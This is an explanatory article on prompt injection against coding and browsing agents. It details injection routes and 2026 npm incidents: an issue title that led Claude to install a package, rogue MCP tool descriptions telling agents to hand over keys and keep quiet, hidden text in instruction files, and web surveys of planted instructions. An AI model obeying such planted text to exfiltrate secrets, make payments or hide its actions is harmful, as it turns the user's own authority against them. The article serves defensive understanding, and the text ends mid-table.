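# Prompt injection against AI agents that install packages and use a person's accounts, payment details and private media

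## How text an agent reads can become an action on a user's accounts

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. With the first chatbots, the result was usually an embarrassing reply. The attack can do more harm when developers connect the model to tools such as a command line, a web browser, an email account or a means of payment. An agent is a model that uses tools to take several steps towards a goal on its own. A coding agent reads and writes software, and can run commands and install other people's code.

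People run these agents on computers that hold their tax returns and family photographs, and in browsers already signed in to shops and banks. Text written by a stranger can therefore lead an agent to make a payment the owner never asked for, or to send private files off the machine.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The program around the model combines the user's request with the developer's standing instructions and often with fetched material, such as a file or a web page. The model reads all of this and produces prose for the user, tool calls, or both. A tool call is a short structured message that names a tool and specifies what to do with it, such as open an address or run a command. The model cannot do these things itself, so the surrounding program carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model already has. The model then reads the whole text again and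 produces its next output. The loop ends when the model gives an answer instead of another call, which may take dozens of rounds in a programming job.

The result of a tool call comes back as text and is added to the same model input as the user's request. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviewed 116 papers, notes that programs typically pass tool outputs back to the model without explicitly marking how far to trust them. Most deployments are meant to give precedence to the developer, then the operator (the business running the service), then the user, and last the environment, meaning everything the agent comes across while it works. A web page is part of the environment, so its text should never override the user. Yet most agents implicitly give such material high trust, a failure that Chu calls "principal trust inversion".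 Chu traces every surveyed attack on the tool-using part of an agent to this failure. This is a good description of what goes wrong, but it is weaker as a finding, because Chu defines that part of the agent by its trust in tool outputs and a single person sorted the papers.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Developers try to mark web pages as untrusted, but a language model takes in everything as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything "gets glued together" before it reaches the model. A label such as "the following is only data" is therefore just more tokens in the sequence. Training can make a model likely to follow the label, but nothing in how the model works forces it to.

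SQL injection is a similar-looking problem in database software, and it has largely been solved. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and its programmer builds each query by pasting the visitor's input into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and so read or delete the whole customer table. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's input separately. The database interprets the command before it handles the input, so it treats whatever fills the gap as a value. This does not depend on detecting malicious input, so rewording an attack does not defeat it.

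Simon Willison, a software developer, had this parallel in mind when he gave prompt injection its name in September 2022. The phrase had appeared on Twitter that May, but his post did much to spread it. The day before Willison's post, Riley Goodside had shared examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was given a sentence to translate but followed a direction inside the sentence instead. It still did so when Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such directions. Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security flaw, since companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to text from strangers. He hoped for something like a parameterised prompt, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had two such slots, and that text in the data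 slot could still override the instructions. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the current design of language models.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre came to think that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection did harm. In December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that web developers who reason from SQL will expect a similar fix, and that there may never be one. Parameterised queries work because a database already distinguishes instructions from data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train models to favour some text over other text, mark passages as data, or run a detector over incoming content. David C regards all of these as attempts to add the distinction to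 a technology that lacks it. They make a successful attack less likely but do not rule it out.

People disagree about how much it matters that some attacks still succeed. Willison argues that in web security, stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. A possible reply is that banks tolerate some fraud and people fall for scams too. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how often attacks succeed, how many attempts an attacker gets and how much harm a single success does.

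Developers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. The user is the victim of prompt injection attacks on agents, but Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model company.

### Indirect injection

In Goodside's examples the person typing was the attacker, which makes them direct injection. In indirect injection, the attacker never touches the victim's system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this form and studied it systematically for the first time in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker could place instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve later for someone else. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat (Microsoft's search assistant built on GPT-4),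 on code-completion engines, and on applications they built for the study.

Greshake and colleagues' account of how planted text reaches a model still covers most cases. An attacker can leave the text on a web page or in a code repository for a search to retrieve, or email it to a chosen person whose assistant reads the inbox. A user may also copy it from the attacker's site and paste it in without noticing. If the model accepts images, the text can be inside one. Greshake and colleagues found that text invisible to a person looking at a page still affected the Bing Chat sidebar when the model read that page. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview, which the system treats as an instruction from the recruiter.

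Greshake and colleagues listed outcomes including fraud, the theft of credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act as a user), and messages that spread from one email assistant to the next. They also observed that an attacker might only have to state a goal, because the model could work out the steps. This matters more now because agents have become much better at working out steps. Greshake and colleagues used demonstrations and qualitative observations to establish that indirect injection was possible on real products, but they did not estimate how often it would succeed.

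### Packages and install scripts

Programmers seldom write all their code themselves. They install packages, which are bundles of reusable software that others have published. The main registry for packages in JavaScript, the language of most web pages, is npm. A package usually needs other packages, called its dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. The installer fetches all of these automatically, so installing one package can bring in code from many people the programmer has never heard of.

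Some packages also carry install scripts, which can run during installation, before anyone has used the package. According to npm's *scripts* documentation, these scripts run before, during and after the install step, and they can be any kind of executable file, not just JavaScript. The documentation gives only one valid use for scripts that run before or during the install step, which is compiling parts of a package for the machine it is being installed on. It tells package authors that they should almost never need to write one.

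Until the middle of 2026, npm ran install scripts by default for every dependency in the tree. The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) reported that GitHub, which runs npm, called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface" in the npm ecosystem. Attackers liked them because, as GitHub explained, a script can steal credentials at installation without waiting for someone to run the package's ordinary code. In June, GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that from version 12, npm would run a dependency's install scripts only if the project's own list of approved packages allowed them. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirmed in July that version 12 was out with this default. The new version also stops npm from fetching dependencies from code repositories or other web addresses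 unless someone explicitly permits it.

The current version of npm no longer runs a package's scripts automatically during installation, as older descriptions of it state, but earlier versions still do. The change affects only installation. A malicious author can still put harmful instructions in the package's ordinary code, which runs later, when the project uses it.

### The code route and the text route

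A package can therefore hurt the person who installs it in two quite different ways.

A malicious package can run code with the rights of whoever installed it, which on a home computer usually means access to everything in that person's folders. Someone who installed the same package by hand, without any AI, would be just as exposed. Security people call this kind of attack supply-chain compromise and have dealt with it for years.

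A package also contains text, such as a description, a manual and comments in the code. It may include an instruction file, which coding agents read as guidance on how to work in a project, or a skill, which is an installable set of written instructions that gives an agent a new ability. When an agent reads any of this text, it becomes part of the same input as the user's request. If someone has planted an instruction in the text, the agent may follow it using its own tools and cause damage, even though no code in the package has run.

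Only this text route is prompt injection, and it needs different protections from the code route. Blocking install scripts doesn't stop an agent from following an instruction planted in a manual, and a scanner looking for malicious code may find none in plain English. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still do harm if it installed a package whose code steals passwords. Chu makes the same point with two reported cases that a widely used industry list of AI vulnerabilities puts under one heading. In one, a malicious MCP server (a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol) secretly copied out users' email. In the other, a file inside a project led GitHub's Copilot assistant to run an attacker's code. Checking where installed software comes from helps against the malicious server, but the Copilot case requires limits on what the agent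 can do with the content it reads.

One route can lead to the other when written instructions cause an agent to run malicious code. In August 2026, Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* described a hypothetical package whose testing instructions have the agent first fetch a second package, which steals data when it runs. Fetching the second package looks like an ordinary setup step. Willison used the example to question one company's reported success in stopping injection. Anyone classifying a real incident like this would have to say whether they were classifying the instructions or the code that stole the data.

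### Borrowed authority

In the text route, the attacker has no password or access to the victim's computer, so they manipulate the agent, which has both because the user gave them to it. "Confused deputy" is an old computer security term for a program that someone manipulates into misusing authority it holds for another purpose.

The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the administrators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the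 billing file entered that. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in the directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

Nobody had broken a rule. The code that wrote the output was correct when its author wrote it, and became dangerous only when the administrators gave the program extra permission. According to Hardy, the fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the administrators, and could not specify which one it was using. He proposed giving programs a "capability" instead of a bare file name. A capability both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user could then have passed on only permissions the user already had, which would have protected the bills.

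An agent installing a package is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it holds its user's authority and takes direction from text that other people wrote. Two differences make the agent's case worse. The person who misused Hardy's compiler was a legitimate user of it, whereas someone who plants an instruction for an agent may have no relationship with the victim. Hardy could also identify the two places in the compiler's code where it wrote a file and assign the right authority to each, but a language model has no such places. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that a successful attacker can do whatever direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

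Willison attributes the danger of data theft to a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Each is an ordinary feature; an email assistant, for example, needs access to private email. He worries that users can easily end up with all three by adding tools from different suppliers, none of whom sees the whole set. Sometimes one tool provides all three. GitHub's own MCP server could read public comments written by strangers, read private code, and publish changes where others could see them. The ability to send information out is also easy to overlook, since even loading an image from a website can send data in the image's address.

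Since nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted text, Willison concludes that the safe course is never to give one agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Usually that means removing the agent's ability to send data out. This rule works for protecting secrets but covers payments less well. Untrusted content and the ability to pay can be enough for an agent to cause a loss, even if it reads no private files and sends the attacker no data beyond the payment itself.

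### A home photo project

Suppose someone has a small JavaScript program that displays family pictures, and asks a coding agent to add a library that sorts them by date taken. The agent can run commands on the computer where the pictures are stored and use a browser that is signed in to a payment account.

The agent reads a few package descriptions, picks a package and installs it. If the package has a malicious install script, the attacker's code could run at this point, though the current npm won't run the script unless someone has approved it. The agent then opens the manual to learn how to call the library. If an attacker has planted an instruction there, it becomes part of the same input as the owner's request about sorting photographs, and the model produces its next output from both.

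The model may well produce the right output, a few lines of code that sort the pictures, or it may produce a tool call that serves the attacker. The surrounding program receives a well-formed request from the agent and carries it out with the owner's permissions. One such call might read the picture folder, and another might send its contents to an outside address. If the attack targets payments, the agent opens the account in the signed-in browser and submits a transfer. The results are added to the text the model reads, the agent finishes the original job, and the owner sees the photographs in the correct order.

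For harm to reach the owner by the text route, five things have to be true:

1. The agent reads the planted text. An instruction in a package that nobody's agent ever opens does nothing.
2. The agent obeys it, when it could have ignored it or warned the owner.
3. The agent can reach the data or the account. If the pictures were on another computer and the browser were signed out, obedience would gain the attacker little.
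4. The agent can send data out or make a payment. Reading the folder is not yet a theft.
5. No check stops it. The owner might refuse a request for approval, a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach) might block the connection, or the bank might query the transfer.

Because all five conditions must hold, the chance of harm is the chance that the agent reads the text, times the chance that it then obeys, and so on for the remaining conditions. Reducing any of these factors to zero prevents the harm, so remedies can target different points. Measuring one factor doesn't give the overall risk. If researchers put the planted text directly in the agent's path and find that it obeys in 30% of trials, they have set the chance of reading it to one by design, so their result doesn't measure how often such text turns up in real packages.

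A low success rate per attempt can understate the risk from repeated attempts. If an attack succeeds once in a hundred times and an agent meets it a hundred times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. Repeated copies of one text against one model are hardly independent, because if the first fails, the rest will probably fail for the same reason. The attempts are closer to independent if the attacker rewrites the text after each failure, and the chance of success may then exceed 63%.

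Different kinds of public evidence on these attacks bear on different conditions in the list. Incident reports can establish that something happened to real people, but they miss whatever nobody noticed or disclosed. Surveys of live web pages and email measure how much planted text there is for agents to read. Researchers' tests of products in use show whether a complete attack was possible on a particular version at a particular time. Laboratory experiments vary one thing at a time, so they can show what makes an agent more or less likely to obey, though under conditions the experimenter chose. Model evaluations measure the attack success rate, which is how often a model obeys a given set of attacks. Tests of defences measure how far a safeguard lowers that rate and how well it still works once the attacker knows it is there.

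## Incidents reported in package registries

Between February and May 2026, researchers disclosed five attacks that passed through npm or similar registries and involved AI coding tools. In four, the attackers may have meant an agent to read text they had written: a bug report's title, hidden lines in an instruction file, a tool's description, or a package's manual. The fifth, codexui-android, used ordinary code to steal login tokens and involved no planted text. Researchers have described the malicious packages in detail but have much less information on whether any agent followed the planted instructions.

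### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs inside a code editor or as a command-line program installed from npm. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an automated job to their GitHub project to handle issues, which are public bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can open. For each new issue, the job started Claude with access to a command line to analyse the issue and reply. The job copied the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt.

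Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes how a stranger could obtain Cline's publishing credentials by opening a GitHub issue. The attacker puts an instruction to install a package in the issue's title. When the AI agent triaging the issue installs the package, its install script runs the attacker's code on the triage machine. That machine holds little worth stealing apart from Cline's key for using Claude. However, GitHub lets all of a project's automated jobs share a store of saved files, and Cline's nightly release job relied on that store. By tampering with those files, the attacker can run code inside the release job, which holds the credentials for publishing Cline. Those credentials were issued for test versions, but they also worked for public releases.

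Khan tested the first step in a copy of the repository, using his own Claude key. Claude installed the package in every attempt, but Khan does not say how many he made. He did not test the later steps on Cline's real release system, but he had already used the same method of tampering with saved files against other projects.

Cline left the flaw open for more than five weeks after Khan reported it. The dates below come from Khan, Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), a reconstruction by another security researcher, Michael Bargury.

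- **1 January 2026:** Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email.
- **8 January to 7 February:** He tries three more times, once by messaging Cline's chief executive. He gets nothing back except a ticket number.
- **28 January:** Someone opens an issue with an injected title in Cline's real repository.
- **31 January to 3 February:** The nightly release job fails several times in an unusual way.
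- **9 February:** Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the triage job within 30 minutes and begins replacing its credentials.
- **10 February:** An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials. Khan passes this on.
- **11 February:** Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials and that users need do nothing.
- **17 February:** Someone uses an old npm credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline.

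Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. The unauthorised version was published at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. It differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's machine. Likhith (2026), writing for the security firm StepSecurity, reported that the firm's monitoring detected the release 14 minutes later. It still stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times.

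Nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. Cline describes the prompt injection as something an attacker could have done, and its post-mortem contains no log of the triage agent following injected instructions. Khan called the triage job the most obvious entry point but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it.

Bargury goes further, drawing on an archive of public GitHub activity, and concludes with high confidence that the attacker got in through the issue of 28 January. The issue's original title was an injection modelled on Khan's tests, which anyone could see because Khan's copy of the repository was public. Whoever opened the issue closed it after five minutes and renamed it "user error". It appeared 12 days before Khan's article, so the article cannot have given the attacker the idea.

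The circumstantial evidence is strong. The triage job started automatically for any new issue, Claude had followed the instructions in a similar title every time Khan tried one, and three days later the release job began failing the way such jobs do when Khan's own file-tampering tool is used on them. But nobody has published a record of the triage run or of the token being sent out, and the attacker's script was gone by the time Bargury looked for it.

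Cline judged the damage low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, the bad version was available for hours rather than weeks, and the editor extensions were unaffected. It also says nobody accessed user data. Bargury thinks a stolen publishing credential is as serious as this kind of incident gets. Both judgements are reasonable, since whoever held the token chose to install a harmless program but could have shipped code to steal passwords. Bargury suspects that person was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in the hope of a reward, because the same account had probed another company's test project the day before.

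If Bargury is right about how the attacker got in, the attack began by the text route, when the title led an agent to install a package, and continued by the code route from there. OpenClaw reached users through an install script. Cline has since removed the triage job, concluding that letting a model with a command line read strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

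### Malware that writes to the victim's agent

In SANDWORM_MODE and TrapDoor, the prompt injection came after malicious code had already run. Someone installed a malicious package, and its code, among other things, wrote instructions where the victim's coding agent would later read them.

In February 2026, the security firm Socket disclosed SANDWORM_MODE, a set of 19 npm packages, many with names that differed by a typo from those of popular software such as Claude Code. In *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for the security firm Endor Labs, Raj (2026) found code that collected npm and GitHub tokens and cryptocurrency keys, and searched password managers. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) adds that the malware searched the files where a Mac stores Notes and Messages, so it could also have taken private correspondence. The malware was also a worm that used stolen npm tokens to publish infected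 versions of the victim's own packages, which other people would then install. On a programmer's own computer, it waited two to four days before doing most of this, so the victim might not connect the attack with the package.

The worm also installed a rogue MCP server and added it to the settings of coding tools including Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf. An agent learns what a server's tools do from short descriptions, which few users ever look at. The attacker used them for indirect prompt injection, adding instructions to every description for the agent to collect keys and passwords, hand them to the server and keep quiet about it.

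Raj writes that the investigation "confirms active exploitation" and that the campaign was not a proof of concept. But Raj found that the rogue server only saved what it received from the agent in a file on the victim's own disk. Nothing in the server sent that file out, and Raj found no other part of the malware that read it. The attacker may have left the feature unfinished or planned to collect the files later. In the samples Raj examined, the attacker would have received nothing by this route even if an agent had fully obeyed the injection, although the malware's ordinary code could send out data it had gathered itself.

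Raj's term "active exploitation" is accurate for the packages, which were live on npm, but Raj gives no example of an agent obeying the injected instructions. CrowdStrike, which tested its own product against an imitation of the worm, describes the campaign in nearly opposite terms, as "a proof of concept for an emerging attack class". Neither Raj nor CrowdStrike reports a victim. Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication, and npm had removed all of them by the time Raj wrote.

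The TrapDoor campaign was larger, with 34 packages and more than 384 versions across npm, the Python registry PyPI and the Rust registry Crates.io, according to The Hacker News (2026), which drew on Socket's research. The Hacker News dates the first activity to 22 May 2026. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) puts the start at 19 May and lists exactly 384 versions. The packages posed as tools for people who work with cryptocurrency or AI. Their code looked for wallets, cloud credentials, browser data and the keys that programmers use to log in to other computers. The npm packages also checked with Amazon and GitHub whether the credentials they found still worked.

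Some of the npm packages also wrote instruction files for Cursor and Claude Code. These files contained text in characters that an ordinary editor does not display. The hidden text told the agent to run a "security scan" that found secrets and sent them to the attacker.

The malicious package's code had probably already stolen those secrets from any computer it was on, so the planted file added little at first. The file could still help the attacker later, because someone who deletes the package may well leave an innocent-looking instruction file behind, and the agent will read it again the next day.

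The attacker also tried to place such files without a malicious package. They used a GitHub account to propose changes to well-known AI projects, including LangChain, browser-use and OpenHands, that would have added an instruction file presented as documentation. If a project had accepted one, everyone who copied the project and opened it with a coding agent would have received the hidden text. This would have worked at a much larger scale than infecting computers one at a time. According to Phoenix Security, GitHub's website warned that the files contained hidden text, so a careful maintainer could have noticed it.

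Neither The Hacker News nor Phoenix Security describes an agent that obeyed the hidden instructions, and neither mentions a project that accepted a proposed change. Socket thought the attacker was likely testing whether such files could get into projects through ordinary contributions. Phoenix Security was less cautious, writing that the assistant "silently exfiltrates local secrets" when it acts on the instructions, and that they "fire automatically". A coding tool may well load an instruction file automatically, but Phoenix Security reports no test or victim to show that a model then obeyed one.

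### PromptMink

The attackers behind the PromptMink campaign may have tried to make agents choose a malicious package. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, Pezo (2026) traced the campaign for the security firm ReversingLabs and attributed it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Over seven months, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages.

The packages came in two layers. A bait package did something useful for cryptocurrency developers and contained no malicious code, but it depended on many reputable packages and one that stole secrets. When npm removed the harmful dependency, the attackers published the same code under another name and made the bait package depend on that instead, so the bait kept its good reputation. The first versions of the malware collected files where developers keep passwords and wallet keys. Later versions also gave the attackers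 remote access to the computer and copied whole projects.

On 28 February 2026, a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) added one of the bait packages to an automated cryptocurrency trading program. The commit lists Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, as co-author. Pezo says that installing the bait package also installed the harmful dependency, which ran and exposed the wallets and funds of the program's users. Pezo had found one earlier trace of the campaign's packages in use, a January post by a bot on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post about their work. The bot wrote that it had created a cryptocurrency and that the same bait package had supplied a function it needed.

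Pezo infers from these two examples and the style of the packages' manuals that the "real targets might have been the AI coding agents". The manuals are long, boastful and closely matched to particular programming jobs, which could make a model more likely to choose the packages for those jobs. Pezo also points out that an attacker can test different manuals on the same model the victim uses until one works, but would get few chances to practise on a human victim. Pezo has no evidence that these attackers ran such tests.

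A simpler explanation for the manuals is that a language model wrote them, since models readily write long, flattering descriptions of packages for any reader. The attackers used AI to write their packages and left one of the model's questions in a manual by mistake. Pezo also suggests that the attackers moved their code into compiled files to hide it from language models, but explains elsewhere that they did this because their earlier versions kept getting caught and removed. Compiled files also hide code from security scanners and people.

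There is also direct evidence that the attackers targeted people. Rizzo's *Mapping The Contagious Trader Delivery Network*, published by the security firm Panther, reports PromptMink packages in more than 45 GitHub repositories, most of them offering trading bots. Accounts on X with large followings promoted such repositories, and a Reddit user linked to one under a post about earning $100,000 a month. The attackers had also inflated the repositories' popularity ratings. These methods appeal to people who want to get rich, although some of those people may then have asked an agent to set up the bot.

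The commit is weaker evidence than its co-author line suggests, because that line is only text in the record of a change. Rizzo found that people in the same wider campaign had put real developers' names on commits those developers never made. Rizzo did not report this for the trading program, and its makers had no obvious reason to fake Claude's involvement. But even a genuine line doesn't show whether the programmer named the package or Claude found it on its own. Only a record of their conversation would settle this, and Pezo doesn't provide one.

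Pezo opens the article with the stronger claim that the attackers' packages have been more successful at tricking coding agents than at tricking humans. Supporting that claim would require knowing how often agents and people each came across the packages and how often each installed them, but Pezo has only two cases involving agents and no count for people. The evidence makes it likely that an agent helped bring the malware into one project, but it does not establish that agents were the main target. Laboratory experiments can test whether a flattering manual makes agents more likely to choose a package, but they cannot show what these attackers intended.

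Whether PromptMink counts as prompt injection depends on how the term is defined. The manuals made false claims about a product, and an agent that believed them would have made a bad choice while doing its job. Pezo quotes no planted instruction telling an agent to do something its user had not asked for. A rule against obeying instructions found in packages would not have helped, because an agent has to read a package's description to decide whether the package is any good.

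### codexui-android

The npm package codexui-android let people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through a web page from another device. In *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens*, Eriksen reported for the security firm Aikido that the package worked as advertised and had about 27,000 downloads a week. For roughly a month, it had also sent the user's Codex login tokens to a server controlled by the package's author every time it started. Aikido shared the finding on 27 May 2026, according to Hackread's *27,000-Download Codex UI Tool Secretly Stole OpenAI Refresh Tokens* (2026). The package was still available when The Hacker News (2026) covered the story and reported over 29,000 weekly downloads.

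The author included the malicious code only in the npm version, not in the public source on GitHub, so reading that source before installing would not have revealed the theft. The server that received the stolen data had a name similar to that of a common error-reporting service, which made the traffic look routine. Two Android apps by the same author fetched the package when they started. They had over 60,000 combined downloads, according to The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads*. After Aikido contacted the author, the author posted that they had lost access to their npm account, then deleted the post and published a statement that did not address the findings.

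Eriksen writes that one of the stolen tokens does not expire, so the thief could keep using the victim's account unnoticed. Blocking install scripts would not have prevented the theft, because the code ran when people started the program. The package was conventional malware that worked without an agent reading anything, although it was aimed at people who use agents and the press covered it as an AI security story.

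The codexui-android theft also needed the least luck. A person only had to install a useful program and log in, whereas TrapDoor's pull requests needed a maintainer to accept a strange file and an agent to then follow its instructions.

### Limits of incident reports

These reports all come from people who studied packages and public repositories. They could read the malicious code, count its versions and track the accounts that published it, but they could not see what happened on the computers of people who installed it. Evidence that an agent followed the malicious instructions would be on those computers, in the record of what the agent read and did. Bargury could reconstruct part of the Cline attack because the planted text was in a public issue and an archive had kept a copy. No such archive will exist if an agent on someone's home computer reads a manual containing planted instructions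 and sends out a folder of photographs.

Even on a computer with security software, an agent that follows injected instructions may be hard to spot. CrowdStrike looked for signs of 14 of the SANDWORM_MODE worm's behaviours. Nine gave a usable signal, and only two were reliable enough for alerts that customers would see. The worm ran commands, changed settings and contacted other services, as coding agents routinely do. No agent is confirmed to have obeyed the instructions in TrapDoor or SANDWORM_MODE, but some may have done so unnoticed.

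Download figures do not reliably show how many computers were infected. A download may come from a person, an automated build, or a security company collecting a sample, and some of the codexui-android downloads may have come from the author's own Android apps. Even a reliable count of infected computers would not show how likely an agent is to obey the injected text, because incident reports do not cover the agents that read it and ignored it.

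Most of the firms behind these reports sell protection against the attacks they describe. Phoenix Security ends its report by offering customers a ready-made TrapDoor configuration for its product, and Pezo recommends connecting coding agents to ReversingLabs' package database. These firms have a reason to find that a threat is new and serious, and to put "AI" in the headline. Their technical findings can still be right, and other researchers can check what a package contains. Several of the most useful facts here also went against the publisher's interest, such as Raj's finding that the rogue server sent nothing out and CrowdStrike's admission of how little it could detect. Claims about what attackers intended, or what agents would do, are harder to check and deserve more suspicion.

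Companies that suffer an attack, by contrast, have an interest in understating the harm. Cline assured Khan on 11 February that the old credentials no longer worked, but someone used one six days later. Cline then corrected its statement and published a frank account, but the company is still the main source for the claim that no user lost any data.

None of the five cases includes a confirmed payment by an agent on an attacker's instructions, or a confirmed theft of someone's photographs or recordings. These packages were built to steal wallets and credentials, which a thief could use to take money without going through the victim's agent.

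| Case | Route | Did an agent obey planted text? | Confirmed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, February | Text to get in (probable), then code | Yes, in Khan's copy of the repository. Probable in the real one, but no log is public | A publishing token, and an unauthorised release with about 4,000 downloads. Cline says no user data was taken |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February | Code, which then planted text in a rogue MCP server | No case reported by Raj or CrowdStrike | No victim reported by either |
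| PromptMink, disclosed April | Code, possibly helped by manuals that appealed to agents | No planted instruction reported. An agent apparently helped add the package to one project | Pezo reports exposed wallets, but no stolen sum |
| TrapDoor, May | Code, which also planted text; text alone in changes proposed to AI projects | No case reported by The Hacker News or Phoenix Security | No victim or sum identified by either |
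| codexui-android, May | Code only | No text planted | Eriksen found that the program sent out login tokens at every start. Number of victims unknown |

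## Surveys of web pages and email for planted instructions

Surveys search a large body of web pages or email for injected instructions, whether or not the instructions ever harmed anyone, whereas incident reports start from an attack that somebody noticed.

In 2026, two research teams searched archives of the public web, and several security firms searched pages and messages that their own products had scanned. They found thousands of planted instructions, most of them jokes, protests against AI scrapers, or advertising. A small share were attempts to get money or secrets, but none of the investigators reported that a real user's agent had handed over either.

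### How the searches work

Searching for phrases that attackers are known to use, such as a demand that the model disregard its earlier instructions, also turns up harmless text, because people who write about prompt injection use the same phrases. When Google tried a simple search of the public web, most of the hits were harmless, and many came from research papers, educational posts and security articles.

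Google's study, published in April 2026, used Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. The researchers first searched for known injection phrases. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject, and people checked the results. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, so the study left out most social media. Google says people have seen injections there too, and plans to study them separately.

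In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026, revised November), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases, which they compiled from earlier research and attack reports and expanded with synonyms. The search produced 27,860 matches. After grouping and reviewing these, they accepted 12,075, fewer than half, as real injections.

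Khodayari and colleagues were less strict when checking matches in headers, the short technical fields that a web server sends with each page and that browsers do not display. They counted every match there as genuine because such phrases have no ordinary use in headers. The assumption is reasonable, but about half of their final collection depends on it.

Security firms search their telemetry, the data that their own products collect. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team published such a survey in March 2026. In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten live pages that the security firm Forcepoint had found by searching for four stock phrases. Telemetry may include pages that a public archive misses, but outsiders cannot repeat the search. Neither firm says how many pages it examined.

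### How common planted text is

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections in Common Crawl, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that opened a thousand random pages a day would open one of these pages roughly every four months, but real agents do not choose pages at random. The rate was lower on the 10,000 most popular sites, which should reduce an ordinary user's exposure. However, an attacker who pushes a page up the search results can make an agent much more likely to open it when searching for something specific.

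All those pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Site owners were responsible for 81% of the injections, and a line that an owner adds to a page template or header appears across the whole site. Another 18% were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220 injections, on 127 pages, were in comments and similar user posts. This low number is mildly reassuring because comments are an easy way for a stranger to get text onto a reputable site, though the results might be quite different for social media.

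Khodayari and colleagues also searched two services that scan machines connected to the internet, which brought their collection to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and one template, an instruction for the model to repeat a fixed string forever, appears on 1,018 hosts. Almost exactly as many hosts use one non-standard header, so a single operator or piece of software may well be responsible for half the hosts in the collection.

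The planted text is often old. Khodayari and colleagues checked earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year before, 66% already had an injection then. They conclude that injections are highly durable, but their sample included only pages that still had one in October 2025, so it missed injections that owners had already removed. When they reopened pages in January 2026 to see whether people could read the injected text, about a third of the injections in the body of a page were gone.

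### What the text asks for

Google sorted the planted instructions it found into six groups. Some site owners were playing pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone. Others gave AI summarisers helpful guidance, promoted their own business, or tried to keep AI agents away. One site in this last group tried to lure agents to a second page that never finishes loading. The two malicious groups were attempts to steal data and to delete files from the AI user's computer.

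Google found only a small number of attempts at theft, and its example was a website author's experiment. It thought the file-deletion example was unlikely to work. It also saw no significant use of the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025. Most of the planted text came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking.

Khodayari and colleagues reached a similar picture with actual counts. One text can serve several purposes, so the rows below overlap.

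| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
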